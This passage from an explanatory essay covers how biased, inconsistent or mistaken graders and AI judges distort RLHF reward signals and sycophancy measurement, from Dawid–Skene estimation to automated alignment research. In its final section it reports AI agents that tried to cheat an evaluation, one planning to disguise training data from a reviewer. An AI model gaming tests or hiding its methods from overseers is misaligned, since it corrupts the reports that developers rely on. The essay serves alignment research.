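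The first training set contained opinion questions, and a probe trained on it alone treated any agreement as sycophantic. The researchers then added movie reviews whose sentiment they already knew, so they could label agreement as sycophantic only if the user had misread the review. These labels let the probe learn to distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a correct reading.

In the main test, a language model commented on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like the poem, claiming to dislike it, or giving no opinion. A model that ignores the user's opinion should be equally positive whether the user claims to like or dislike the poem. For one model that Papadatos and Freedman measured, comments were more positive than the no-opinion comments for 70% of poems when the user claimed to like them and 7% when the user claimed to dislike them. When they selected the best of up to 32 drafts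 with a public reward model called UltraRM, this difference grew with the number of drafts, but with the penalty it shrank.

The result shows that the approach can work, but the test was easy. The probe's training data included feedback on other poems, the task did not involve factual questions, and choosing among 32 drafts applies less optimization pressure than much reinforcement learning does. Papadatos and Freedman also left the effect on answer quality for later work. Shapira and colleagues consider that the more important question, since a developer with a good detector can always reduce agreement by penalizing it heavily.

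### Inferring who is reliable

An agreement penalty corrects one known bias. Developers could instead try to estimate each grader's errors from the grades. Statisticians first did this for medical records, where several doctors might record different answers for the same patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the patient's true answer.

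The method starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate how often each grader m gives each answer when the truth is k. Call this θ_m(answer | k).
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth for every item, P(truth is k) ∝ π_k × Π θ_m(grader m's answer | k), where π_k is how common k is overall and the product runs over the graders.

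The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one grader turns out to be right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and true and false statements are equally common. If the first grader marks a statement true and the other two mark it false, the odds that it is true are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method sides with the more accurate grader over the majority.

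Correcting for estimated grader error can improve labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 graders, two of whom were wrong more often than right. When graders missed true matches more often than they reported false ones, the Dawid–Skene method recovered the correct label 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points more often than a majority vote did. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points in a simulation without the two bad graders.

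### Four graders who share a misconception

*ExeCRE* (2026), which applies the method to checking computer code, notes that the method assumes graders' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. This assumption fails when graders share a misconception.

Suppose five graders mark 1,000 statements as true or false. Four of them share the same false beliefs and so mark the same 400 statements incorrectly, while the fifth marks every statement correctly. The majority vote always matches the four, so the first step rates them 100% accurate and the fifth 60%. The second step then confirms the majority's answers, and repeating the steps doesn't change the result.

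If the method started from the correct answers, it would rate the fifth grader 100% accurate and keep those answers, but a developer who had them would not need the method. If the fifth grader is right, the method has to treat the other four as independent graders who are each right 60% of the time and agree on all 1,000 statements by chance, which is extremely improbable. Their agreement is much more probable if they are all accurate. Under the method's assumption of independence, the false explanation therefore fits the data better, and more statements would increase its advantage.

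Narrower misconceptions cause the same problem on the questions they affect. If all five graders have a 90% accuracy rating from other topics and four of them believe the distance story, the method gives odds of 9³, or 729, to 1 that the story is true.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators may have systematic biases. The method can correct for one grader who is too lenient, but not for a bias that most graders share. Replacing people with AI models does not ensure independence either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

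Developers can calibrate the estimates using questions whose answers they have established independently. In the example, even 20 such questions would probably be enough to show that the fifth grader was the reliable one, provided the other four get some of them wrong. Developers can also collect a different kind of information with the Bayesian truth serum, a method in which graders predict one another's answers.

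### The same choices from opposite goals

Correcting a grader's errors requires knowing which of her choices are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no one can identify them from her behavior alone, no matter how much of it they observe.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into choices and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any R, some planner connects the two. Take a grader who picks the true answer on every topic except the seasons, where she picks the distance story. All of these explanations fit:

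| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| True answers | Well, except that she is mistaken about the seasons |
| Exactly the answers she picks | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habits that happen to produce these choices |
| False answers | So badly that she succeeds only on the seasons |

Watching her grade more answers would not help, because the explanations predict the same choices in every situation. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, the second and third explanations are simpler than the first, because they need little more than a list of her choices. The first also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each bias is. The fourth is barely longer than the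 first, because it only reverses her goal and her way of pursuing it.

The Dawid–Skene method has a small version of the same problem. If we swap "true" and "false" for every statement and change each grader's accuracy from 90% to 10%, the model predicts exactly the same grades. Starting from the majority vote chooses between these two solutions by assuming that most graders are usually right.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because they state what counts as a reasonable choice and observation cannot establish them. Ordinary RLHF already relies on one through the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that graders want the better answer and that their mistakes are random, so anything they choose consistently counts as something they want. That assumption is too strong for people with systematic biases. The agreement penalty adds the assumption that graders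 should never reward endorsing a known falsehood.

Weaker assumptions might be enough. A developer could show the grader that Australia has summer in January and let her choose again. If she switches to the tilt answer, most people would conclude that she wanted the truth all along and had made a mistake. But the evidence could instead have changed what she wanted, from the distance answer to the tilt answer. Treating her informed choice as her real preference is a normative assumption, though few people would object to it for questions of fact. It is harder to apply to the minimum wage, where people disagree about which information is relevant and who should present it.

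Armstrong and Mindermann do not see their result as a reason to despair. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. The difficulty is stating those assumptions precisely enough for a program to use.

### Graders who contradict themselves

Some grades may not express any stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited two public datasets by looking for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

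The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. It includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

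These errors don't average out as random errors would. The more consistent half of the graders rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent graders reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the ratings towards permissiveness. Part of the pattern could instead arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

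The changed labels are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these graders improves a reward model, and they note that consistency checks miss people who consistently apply the wrong criterion, such as judging "helpful" answers by how comforting they are. Someone with a firm misconception would also pass these checks. Suppose 40% of graders firmly believe the distance explanation, 30% firmly believe the tilt explanation, and the rest waver but choose tilt 70% of the time. The tilt answer wins 51% of the votes. After a developer removes the waverers for inconsistency, it wins only 43%.

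The audit is more useful for deciding what to fix. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting ratings when people have no real opinion, as with the greeting, and improving the questions when wording changes the rating. They found no demographic, political or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so developers would have to measure it by repeating some items.

### Tired and distressed graders

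A grader's judgment could also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that graders who work under prolonged stress or spend part of their time labeling disturbing material may start to reward different answers, and that colleagues under the same conditions may change in the same way.

Suppose rested graders prefer a tactful correction to a comforting endorsement 55% of the time, and strained graders prefer it 40% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, graders prefer the correction 47.5% of the time overall. The reward gap changes from 0.20 in favor of the correction to 0.10 in favor of the endorsement. This error is systematic, so it would not average out. Graders would agree about as often as before, so an agreement check could easily miss the problem.

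The idea that strain on graders affects how models answer is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Datasets rarely record how long a grader had been working or what they had just seen, so the proposed audit looks for signs in the finished models' answers, such as how quickly and strongly they validate a user's feelings. These measures have not been shown to be reliable, and many other causes could produce the same style. Companies that employ graders could test the hypothesis more directly by giving them the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

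### AI judges and written rubrics

AI judges have biases too. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites studies in which AI judges favored their own answers, longer answers and certain writing styles. Some judges preferred answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Papadatos and Freedman found that swapping the order of two comments about a poem changed GPT-4's verdict on which was more positive in 17.5% of cases. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 27.5%, though they used only 20 poems. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

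Dubois and colleagues use simulated data to demonstrate a statistical method for separating such biases from noise. It fits scores to a sum of effects for the judge, the model that wrote the answer, the answer's length and other factors, with extra terms for combinations of these. Suppose people give model A an average of 7 and model B an average of 6, while an AI judge based on model A gives them 8 and 5. The judge rates A three points above B and people rate it one point above, so the judge favors its own model by two points. A judge that gave 5 and 4 would be harsher than people but would not change the ranking.

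This comparison treats human ratings as the standard. If people and the judge both favor confident answers, the estimated difference between them will be near zero. Developers can still find the bias by testing whether confidence raises the score when accuracy is held constant, but to do this they need to know which answers are accurate.

Some evidence suggests that AI feedback can help reduce sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman also tested Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, and found that selecting drafts with it reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. Selecting with UltraRM, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences, increased it. The absence of direct human bias in Starling-RM's training might explain the difference, but Starling-RM is also the smaller model and may have been less able to learn a preference for flattery. Papadatos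 and Freedman add that the AI that generated its training data also had sycophantic tendencies.

A rubric, a written list of what an answer should contain, gives a judge less freedom. A rubric for the seasons question might award points for naming the tilt of the Earth's axis and for explaining why Australia has summer in January. A judge using this rubric would mark down the distance answer even if the judge believed it. But whoever writes the rubric has to know the answer, and vague criteria allow bias to affect the grades again. A rubric like the "supportiveness" instructions that Claude Opus wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues would lead even a judge who followed it faithfully to reward sycophancy.

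### Automated researchers

Once developers have a test for sycophancy, AI agents can search for ways to reduce it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, describes such a search across ten alignment failures. The researchers gave five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, less sycophantic, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

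The score came from tests of whether the model gives in to a user's wrong answer, adjusts its feedback to the user's opinion, or sides with people who describe their own bad behavior. For each test, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score was closed by training. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero.

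Of the agents' sycophancy methods, 98% trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. In two runs with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, in which users with false assumptions push back over several turns. It outscored the best idea from experienced human researchers as well, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

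The methods had side effects that the study could only partly measure. The models selected for all ten failures became worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check for lost abilities was too imprecise to rule out drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Some agents also tried to cheat. One planned to vary the wording of its training data so that a reviewer would not notice its resemblance to a sycophancy test. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 became a reported method.

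In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

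If these results hold up, reducing a measurable form of sycophancy may soon take little effort. The agents needed no human approval during the search, but people had chosen the tests and decided what counted as a good answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. A benchmark with a wrong answer key could be worse, because the agents would train the model towards the error and report the result as progress.
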